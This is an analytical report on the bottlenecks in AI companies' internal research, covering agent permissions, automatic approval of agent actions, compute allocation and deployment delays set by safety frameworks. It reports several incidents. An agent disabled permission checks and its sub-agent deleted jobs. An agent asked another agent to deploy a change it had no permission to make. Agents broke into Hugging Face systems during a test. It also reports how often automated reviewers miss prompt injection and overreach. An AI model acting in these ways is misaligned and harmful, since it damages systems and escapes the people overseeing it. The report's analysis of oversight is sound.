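Lists of permitted commands supplement the sandbox. At OpenAI, Codex can check the status of cluster jobs and read their logs without approval, because those commands change nothing. OpenAI can block dangerous commands or require approval for them, and users cannot override the rules that administrators enforce. When Codex needs to act outside its sandbox, a user can approve that one action or all actions of that type for the session.

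A list of actions an agent may take without asking is useful only if it separates harmless actions from risky ones. A rule that lets the agent read logs is narrow, but a rule that lets it run any Python program permits almost anything a programmer can do. If the list is too narrow, the agent stops every few minutes to ask about something harmless.

### Why agents make the trade-off sharper

An agent that can read only one folder is safe but not much use for AI research. To improve a training method, it may need access to the training code, past experiment results and many chips, and each permission increases the damage that a mistake or a hijacking could do. Anthropic writes that in mid-2025 it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. A year later, that level of access was routine and had made Anthropic's developers more productive.

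The expected damage from a task is the probability of a serious failure multiplied by the damage the failure would do. If better training reduces that probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the company gives the agent enough access to destroy 20 times as much work, the expected damage per task doubles. If the company also runs ten times as many tasks, the total expected damage is 20 times what it was.

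The benefits grow too, so the company may still be right to grant the access, but reliability alone is a poor reason to remove limits. Companies also monitor their agents to detect and investigate harmful actions that the limits did not prevent.

A similar failure has already happened at Anthropic. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have kept the permission checks on.

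Limits on one agent can also fail if it can get help from another. Clinton describes an agent that diagnoses production incidents but has no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it contacted a second Claude agent on Slack and asked it to deploy the fix. A human review stopped the request. Clinton concludes that an agent's permissions have to include its access to other agents, which makes it considerably harder to work out what any one agent can do.

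### One crashed training job

An agent asked to find out why a training job keeps crashing, as Claude was in the case from the previous section, might need these permissions:

| What the agent does | Permission it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the job's status and logs | Read access to the cluster | Logs can contain passwords or private data |
| Compares the code with the last version that worked | Read access to the training code | The code contains research secrets |
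| Checks settings and software versions | Read access to the job's configuration | Settings can reveal login details |
| Examines the data the job was processing | Read access to the training data | The data may be confidential |
| Checks the saved model for corrupted numbers | Access to model weights | Someone could steal the model |
| Looks up the error or downloads an update | Outbound network access | Data can leave and hidden instructions can enter |
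| Reproduces the crash in a small test | Permission to start jobs | The test could use chips that other work needs |
| Applies a fix and restarts the job | Permission to change code and to stop and start jobs | The agent could stop the wrong jobs |

The first three rows are probably enough for many crashes, and none of them requires permission to change anything. Clinton's incident agent can only read production logs, write new documents and post in company channels. That is sensible for diagnosis, but someone else has to apply the fix. Other crashes appear only when a job runs at full size with real data, so a company can't always avoid the riskier rows by giving the agent a small copy of the job.

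Suppose an engineer would take eight hours to find and fix a problem, while an agent needs 30 minutes of working time. Without interruptions, the agent would be 16 times as fast. If it has to stop for four approvals and each takes half an hour to arrive, the task takes two and a half hours, and the speedup falls to 3.2. Automating three of the approvals would cut the task to an hour, half of it spent waiting for the remaining approval, and raise the speedup to 8.

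### OpenAI's withdrawal of an internal model

In July 2026, OpenAI restricted access to one of its research models. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI models had reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Anthropic reported incidents from its own cybersecurity tests that summer (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

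The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". According to OpenAI's technical report, only a small number of employees had been using the model, and by 23 July the company had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version.

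OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It announced no end date. Models can return to use only for specific workloads, with restrictions on their environment and network access, and with monitoring and review.

Few people had used the prototype, so losing it probably delayed less work than the emergency limits on the surrounding research systems. OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access for jobs in the affected research environment and removed the service that had supplied their software packages. It acknowledged that its strict controls came "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) reported that some research workloads were slowly resuming and others still needed upgrades.

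Some of the limits are meant to last. High-risk jobs can no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another system, although for specific needs they can use a service that stores copies of web pages. Other research jobs can use that service to fetch live pages only on a case-by-case basis. OpenAI has not quantified the delay, but the incident shows how quickly a company can reverse a trend towards wider access.

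### Granting permission automatically

A company can enforce these limits without having a person approve every step. It can attach permissions to roles, so that every agent assigned to diagnose crashes gets the same narrow set, and it can have software decide on exceptions. Anthropic, for example, has Claude assess the risk of each new project during security review, and a team can approve its own project if Claude rates the risk low enough. Clinton reports that automating this one review saved most of the application security team's time.

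OpenAI has the most detailed evidence on individual actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or rejects whatever Codex asks to do outside its sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After four of those rejections Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

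With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI says automatic review reduces stops roughly 200-fold overall. If each stop took a person one minute, automatic review would save almost 12 hours of human attention per 10,000 actions. It would save agents much more time than that if they would otherwise sit idle until someone noticed each request.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* supports the same conclusion. It reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in automatic mode than under the previous default. That figure covers all use of Claude Code, including by customers, so the gain for Anthropic's own researchers could be larger or smaller.

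These figures count interruptions and don't measure how much sooner research gets done. An agent might have continued with other work while it waited, or the experiment might have been waiting for chips anyway. The saving also applies mainly to small, frequent requests. Automatically approving a network connection doesn't help a researcher who is waiting for a second person to authorise access to weights.

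Approval fatigue is as much a problem here as in code review, so a person may not catch dangerous requests that software approves. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had permitted every command that began with the word "python", which made the approval step nearly meaningless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that automatic checks matched or outperformed human approval in the company's internal attacks, in outside security tests and in its analysis of real sessions.

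But automatic reviewers still miss things. OpenAI's reviewer correctly rejected 99.3% of artificial test cases involving prompt injection and 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far on its own, such as by making an irreversible change. Missing nearly one in ten cases of overreach would be much harder to accept on a training cluster than in a sandboxed coding project. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

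Companies could show their progress by tracking what they allow their agents to do. Chan and colleagues propose "AI permission lists" for this purpose and consider them one of the easier measures to start with. These lists and records of how long agents wait for approval would together show which limits still slow research.

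## Competition for computing power inside the company

An AI agent with every permission it needs still can't test an idea until someone assigns it chips. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in May that the company could use new chips almost immediately. Until more chips arrive, managers have to choose which projects to run.

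### How companies divide their chips

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to *The finances of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI still spends more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

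Five kinds of work compete for these chips:

- answering customers' requests, which brings in most of the money
- the final training runs that produce the next model
- experiments, including trial runs that never become a product
- safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or studying why it misbehaves
- running the company's own agents, which use chips whenever they read, write or plan

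Most of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute companies use to run agents for research.

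Managers at Anthropic have divided the company's chips in daily meetings. *Krishna Rao* (2026), an Invest Like the Best interview with the company's finance chief, describes three competing uses: model development, internal use and customers. Rao spends 30 to 40% of his time on compute. Model development has a guaranteed minimum, and managers shift the rest among the three uses according to the return they expect. Rao said the company would keep to that minimum "even if it means it's harder to serve customers", according to *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

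A rough calculation shows why research might need such a guarantee. Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. If less than a third of that compute served customers, each dollar of it brought in more than $6. An experiment brings in nothing on the day it runs, and most experiments probably never will. Managers who compared the two uses every morning by immediate return would keep taking chips from research until the company had no competitive model to sell. (The $6 is an average, so the next dollar of compute for customers could earn much less.)

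Theory is only a loose guide to the right split. A developer can often get the same performance by training a model for longer or by letting it compute for longer on each request. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that, under simple assumptions, the most efficient mix uses about the same amount of compute for training as for answering requests. Anthropic spends much more on computing power for research than for serving customers, possibly because demand is growing so fast that this year's research will serve a much larger business next year.

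Google has an even more complicated choice, because it also rents chips to outside customers and uses AI in its search engine and other products. Outsiders know so little about the split that Epoch's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute in late 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip.)

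### Agents and their experiments need the same chips

Agents make experiments easier to write, but running them is still expensive. In the hypothetical project from the earlier sections, a researcher wants to train a model on its hardest examples last. Suppose each test of the idea takes 100 H100 chips for a day. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to figures from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis cited in Wallstreetcn's *硅谷AI现状*, a Chinese article on competition for compute. At that price, one test costs about $5,600.

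A researcher who codes by hand might try three versions of the idea in a week. An agent can write 100 versions in an afternoon, and running them all would cost $564,000 and occupy 10,000 chips for a day. Companies reduced the load on their code reviewers by automating much of the review, but automation can't replace the chips that an experiment runs on.

Running the agents also takes chips. One 2025 thought experiment about a fully automated AI company assumes that a fifth of its compute would run the AI researchers, leaving the rest for their experiments and training runs. If a company runs too many agents, they will leave too few chips for this work and spend their time waiting.

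At Anthropic, experiments presumably count as model development, which has the guaranteed minimum of computing power. Agents count as internal use, so they would have to compete with customers for the rest. A surge in customer demand could then slow the agents while their experiments kept running.

### Noam Shazeer's team at Google

In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, an AI researcher who had left to start his own company. He became co-lead of Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026).

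The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cut contributed to his departure. In his public statement, Shazeer called the move "a difficult decision" and didn't mention compute (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). OpenAI was also eager to hire him. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he had hoped to work with Shazeer since the company's earliest days. Wallstreetcn attributes the departure to the lack of compute but gives no further evidence.

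The same article reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move compute to projects he considers important. The account is second-hand and gives no project or date, so it can't show that Brin made the cut to Shazeer's team. But it is consistent with the Journal's report that executives across the industry "are having to personally intervene" over scarce resources.

A founder who can move chips with one phone call may speed up a neglected project, but then no other team can rely on its allocation. A team that loses its chips halfway through a series of experiments may have to throw away the results it already has. Google could presumably have kept Shazeer's project going, since it gave the chips to someone else. What the other project achieved isn't public, so it's unclear whether Google chose badly.

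### OpenAI's promise of 20% for alignment research

Safety teams are in a weak position in these contests because their work rarely produces revenue or a better benchmark score. In July 2023, OpenAI tried to settle the matter in advance by promising a new team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

In May 2024, less than a year after the promise, Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded it. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

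Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of compute would have shrunk quickly. The promise covered a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023, a fixed amount, while OpenAI's data centre capacity was growing about threefold a year. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been less than 7% of the total a year later and about 2% the year after that. If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the share would have fallen more slowly. Anyone now proposing to shift a percentage of compute from capabilities research to safety would need to specify which total it applies to and who checks it.

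### Can more research labour replace chips?

If agents supply a company with far more research labour while its chips stay the same, how much faster does research go? Economists often approach this kind of question with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute, L is research labour from people and agents, and a is the weight on compute. The important number is r, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When r is negative, labour and compute are complements, just as extra cooks help a kitchen only until every oven is full. When r is positive, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any lack of compute.

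The table sets a at 0.5 and K at 1, and shows how many times faster progress becomes with more labour.

| r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | None |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

With ten times the labour, the answers are fairly close together. With 1,000 times the labour, they range from a doubling to a 266-fold increase. A company in the early stages of automation would therefore have trouble working out r from its own experience, even though r would largely determine what happened later.

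The value of r also determines how much chip allocation matters. If a team's work fits the formula with r = −1, doubling its chips makes it 33% faster before it has agents, and 83% faster once agents have given it ten times the labour. So if labour and compute are complements, arguments over chips should get more intense as agents improve. If r is 0.5, the same increase in labour cuts the gain from doubling the chips from 46% to 21%, and teams would have less reason to argue over them.

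A similar calculation applies to the split between agents and their experiments. Suppose the best split is half and half, and then the company makes its agents *m* times as efficient, so that each chip supplies *m* times as much labour. The best ratio of chips for agents to chips for experiments becomes

m^(r/(1 − r))

If the agents become nine times as efficient and r = −1, the company should cut their share of the chips from half to a quarter, because it already has plenty of labour and needs more experiments. If r = 0.5, it should instead raise their share to 90%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the division of compute among its roles in AI research to future work.

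### Two estimates that contradict each other

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how replaceable compute is. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They reasoned that a company's response to price changes shows how replaceable an input is. If chips become cheap relative to researchers and the company shifts its budget towards chips, it is treating chips as a substitute for people.

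They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − r). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, or an r of about 0.61. With that value and equal weights, ten times the labour would make progress 4.6 times faster.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models rather than computing operations as such. A near-frontier experiment took vastly more compute in 2024 than in 2016. This growth outpaced the fall in the price of a computing operation, so each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without these experiments.

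In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements, so even a million additional researchers would add nothing unless the company could run more of these experiments.

The same 27 observations support either a 4.6-fold gain or no gain, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu see merits in each version. The baseline has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct.

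The data on research compute are the weakest. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year, though the two figures are based on different definitions of research. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong. Their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

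Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Arguments that chips will matter less than they seem to

Estimates of r from other fields, mostly manufacturing, range from about −1.2 to −0.15. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour could speed it up by a factor of 2 to 100. Critics have used such figures to argue that a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without new hardware, would soon stall.

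In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that these studies observed small changes, often only a doubling of the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automation could multiply labour many thousands of times. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

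Davidson also questions whether the number of experiments is fixed. If better algorithms let a company train the same model with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A critic can answer that the frontier moves too, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips for ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen sharply, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed.

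He concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could increase effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

Davidson's estimate of r relies heavily on his intuition about how much unlimited, maximally intelligent labour could speed up progress. He thinks a limit below tenfold is implausible, and he works backwards from there to r. Someone who finds a fivefold limit plausible has little reason to accept his estimate.

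*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay from 2025, tries to make that intuition more solid by comparing three imaginary companies. All of them have the same total compute, 10 million H100-years:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Typical of a frontier company | Mixed, with some of the best | All among the world's best |
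| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, because 800 people can't plan and interpret that many experiments in a week. The essay guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Gaining that much labour should help about as much as losing a similar amount hurts, so AutomatedCorp should be at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and the essay's best guess is 20 times.

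But in the CES formula, when r is negative, cutting labour slows progress more than increasing it by the same factor speeds progress up. With r = −1, cutting labour to a tenth slows progress by a factor of 5.5, while ten times the labour speeds it up by only 1.8. The essay addresses this with the example of a wheat farm, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but having 100 times more hardly improves it. It argues that AI research has no such natural balance point. The compute available to researchers rose more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, and research kept working throughout. It would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped being useful at exactly today's level.

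A commenter on the essay raised the near-frontier problem again, asking whether anyone could have invented reasoning models or tool use by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Models that small might have been unable to learn these skills at all, in which case the experiments would have produced no useful signal. The author suggested that an automated company could accept a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size.

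How a company should divide its chips depends mainly on how small an experiment can be and still predict what happens in a large model. If small experiments are enough, the company can spread its chips across hundreds of agents, each trying different ideas. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, it has to concentrate its chips on a few projects, and most teams won't get the computing power they want.

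*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that Forethought held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They disagreed about how much faster progress would become, with estimates ranging from 2 to 20 times, and expected compute for experiments to be the main bottleneck. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips. Another pointed out that some methods work only at large scale.

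For a 900-fold increase in labour, that range of speedups matches values of r from about −1 to −0.07. Those values cover most of the economic estimates and part of Davidson's preferred range, so the interviews do little to settle the disagreement.

### The chip shortage and the delays that companies add

Some of the waiting comes from a physical shortage of compute that managers can't fix. The rental price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, although the chip was several years old. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. By June, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely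 to be the immediate limit.

A single company can escape part of the shortage by outbidding others. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, whose AI division is a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison quotes. That is more than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Extra chips help the companies that get them. Google DeepMind, for example, partly credits more compute for a model that scored above its usual trend. But the chips in the SpaceX deal already existed, so someone else now has to do without them.

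The delays that a company adds to the shortage have different causes, and better management can do more about some than others.

| Why a team waits | What better allocation could do |
|---|---|
| The company has fewer chips than useful projects | Choose who waits, but not end the waiting |
| Another team has reserved chips that it isn't using | End most of the wait by lending them out |
| The job needs thousands of connected chips at once | Shorten the wait by fitting small jobs around it |
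| The team's code runs on only one type of chip | End the wait, after a lot of engineering |
| Managers cut the team's budget partway through | Prevent it by fixing budgets for a set period |
| Two projects have equally good claims | Settle the dispute sooner |

Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software to assign work among them. Forlini reports that this took years of investment. The software lets the company move chips between serving customers and research as demand changes, which it couldn't do if each kind of work were tied to one kind of chip.

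Some of the remedies conflict. Fixed budgets would protect a team like Shazeer's from sudden cuts, but would leave chips idle whenever a team had nothing ready to run. Anthropic's daily meetings avoid idle chips, but create less certainty for everyone whose work isn't covered by the guaranteed minimum. Waits for chips, like waits for code reviewers, grow steeply when the chips are busy nearly all the time, so a company can keep queues short only by leaving some chips free. At the March rental price, keeping 1,000 H100s idle costs about $56,000 a day.

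The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much companies would gain from allocating computing power better. One thought the gains would be minimal because companies already optimise their use of chips heavily, especially for large experiments. Another expected large gains because parts of a company pursue work of doubtful value and executives can't take in enough information to notice. But this researcher also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies would run anyway.

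Simple arithmetic supports the sceptic on idle chips. If a company keeps 80% of its chips busy, perfect scheduling can give it at most 25% more useful compute. Anthropic's spending on compute grows by that much in about two months. Better scheduling would still be worthwhile, but it wouldn't change the pace of research for long.

### Choosing better experiments

A company could gain more by running fewer experiments that turn out to be pointless. In one example from researchers Forethought interviewed, someone misunderstands a question, runs an experiment to answer it, and realises only from the results that the question was misguided. One of the researchers expected efficiency to improve significantly if every experiment avoided such mistakes. Agents could also watch experiments constantly and stop the hopeless ones early.

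The interviewees disagreed about how much a company could gain from choosing experiments better. One argued that many people already choose well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so agents that picked more of those could achieve a lot.

If agents chose experiments well enough to get the same results with half the compute, the company would in effect have twice as many chips for experiments. At Anthropic's current rate of growth, that doubling is worth about six months of additional spending, compared with two months for perfect scheduling.

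The gain from having agents choose better experiments would probably be smaller for near-frontier experiments, where a company may have only a few runs to choose from. The chips that the agents use would also reduce the gain. Teams would still have to compete for chips, because the agents would find more experiments worth running.

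## Safety rules that delay a company's use of its own models

A team can have the chips, the permissions and the reviewed code it needs and still have to work with an older model, because the company's safety rules keep the newest one out of research. Anthropic announced two delays on 30 November 2026. It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that aims to make future models more capable. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.)

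### How a framework reaches work inside the company

A safety framework usually starts with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add protections. Many thresholds concern misuse by customers, such as help with building weapons. AI research needs a separate threshold because a model can speed up research inside the company without any customer using it.

The company then has to test whether a new model has crossed the threshold, which may keep the model out of use until the results are in. A model that has crossed it may need stronger security. If the company hasn't built that security yet, building it can delay work for much longer than the tests do.

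Finally, someone has to decide whether the company can use the model. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made this decision together. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. The decision may take an hour or a month, depending mostly on how clear the test results are.

These rules cause delays only once a model meets a specified condition. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls them conditional pacing, as opposed to unconditional limits, which apply to every model regardless of test results.

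*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a strict rule under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that such a rule may take effect too late. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so the decision depends on judgement, under heavy pressure to continue. A company that judges its own models presumably faces at least as much pressure.

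### What the three companies have promised

Companies revise their frameworks often, so it matters which version a rule comes from. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research, or if it produced a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months.

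OpenAI had to have stricter security for models at the High level, and it promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had worked out suitable safeguards. It could use models between the two levels throughout its research as long as its security was good enough, and that range probably includes most of the agents discussed so far.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two thresholds for AI research. One was for AI that had already sped up AI development well beyond its historical rate, and the other was for AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. With this version, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews from public launches to large internal deployments of models that reached these thresholds.

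Anthropic has moved away from fixed requirements. In 2025, its safety policy required a set level of security for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, plus a written case about the danger that the model might pursue its own goals. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and relied more on regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

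| Rule | When it applies | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stricter security | High threshold | Commitment |
| OpenAI: halt to development | Critical threshold | Commitment |
| Google DeepMind: safety review | Large internal deployment past a research threshold | Stated procedure |
| Google DeepMind: security levels | Research thresholds | Recommendation |
| Anthropic: safety roadmap | At all times | Goals |
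| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Each model that advances the frontier | Promise, made as an experiment |

A company can remove even its written commitments, because California law lets it rewrite its own safety framework. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Some newer rules apply during training. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

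### Anthropic's delay to its next model

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily in the meantime.

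Anthropic's main step was to move the start of pretraining from November to January. It had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

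Rojas lists other limits from the essay. Anthropic has restricted the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it has done more testing. This is the clearest current case of a safety rule keeping a finished model from the company's own staff. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running models efficiently) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months.

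The staff moves could slow capabilities research for longer than the pretraining delay does, because Anthropic made the earlier moves indefinite. It has not quantified this slowdown.

Customers keep the models they have, and Anthropic has not paused smaller-scale research. Amodei expects that research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. In the example from the earlier sections, the researcher who wants to train models on their hardest examples last could still have an agent write the code and test the idea on small models, but she would have to wait until January to see it in a frontier model.

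One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its chips for later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Neither had any evidence about Anthropic's original schedule, and without it an outsider can't tell how much the company gave up.

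### The cost of a 14-day wait

The second delay will recur each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. Anthropic has promised that for the first 14 days after training, it will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The promise doesn't rule out using the model for safety research during those two weeks. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to formalize its voluntary steps over time. Until the company writes the wait into its safety framework, the legal duty to follow that framework doesn't cover it.

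A simple calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of the cost. Suppose a new model arrives every *T* days and makes research *g* times as fast as the previous model did. During a wait of *w* days, research runs at the old speed, so the average loss of speed is

loss = (w / T) × (1 − 1/g)

If a company develops a new model every 90 days and each one makes research 1.2 times as fast, waiting 14 days to use it reduces research output by (14/90) × (1 − 1/1.2), or about 2.6%. In those 14 days the company does as much research as it would have done in 11.7 days with the new model, so it loses 2.3 days per model, or about nine and a half days a year.

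The loss is larger if models arrive faster or improve by more:

| Days between models | Each model 1.2 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| 45 | 5.2% | 10.4% | 15.6% |
| 30 | 7.8% | 15.6% | 23.3% |
| 14 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the wait for one model ends just as the next one arrives, so research is always one model behind.

The loss from frequent releases looks so large here because each release is still assumed to bring the full gain. If the company instead splits one 1.2-fold improvement into two releases 45 days apart, each makes research about 1.095 times as fast, and the loss is 2.7%, almost the same as with a single release. The loss therefore depends mainly on how much the company's models improve in two weeks. They may improve fairly little in that time at present, but they would improve a lot if AI research were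 speeding itself up.

The rule also has a smaller effect if the company would have spent part of the wait on testing anyway. If it had already planned ten days of tests, a 14-day rule adds only four days, and the 2.6% falls to 0.7%.

It isn't obvious when the 14 days should begin, because a company saves many versions of a model during training and may go on improving it for months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact model weights, and use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue throughout, partly because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

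### Estimates that include the feedback

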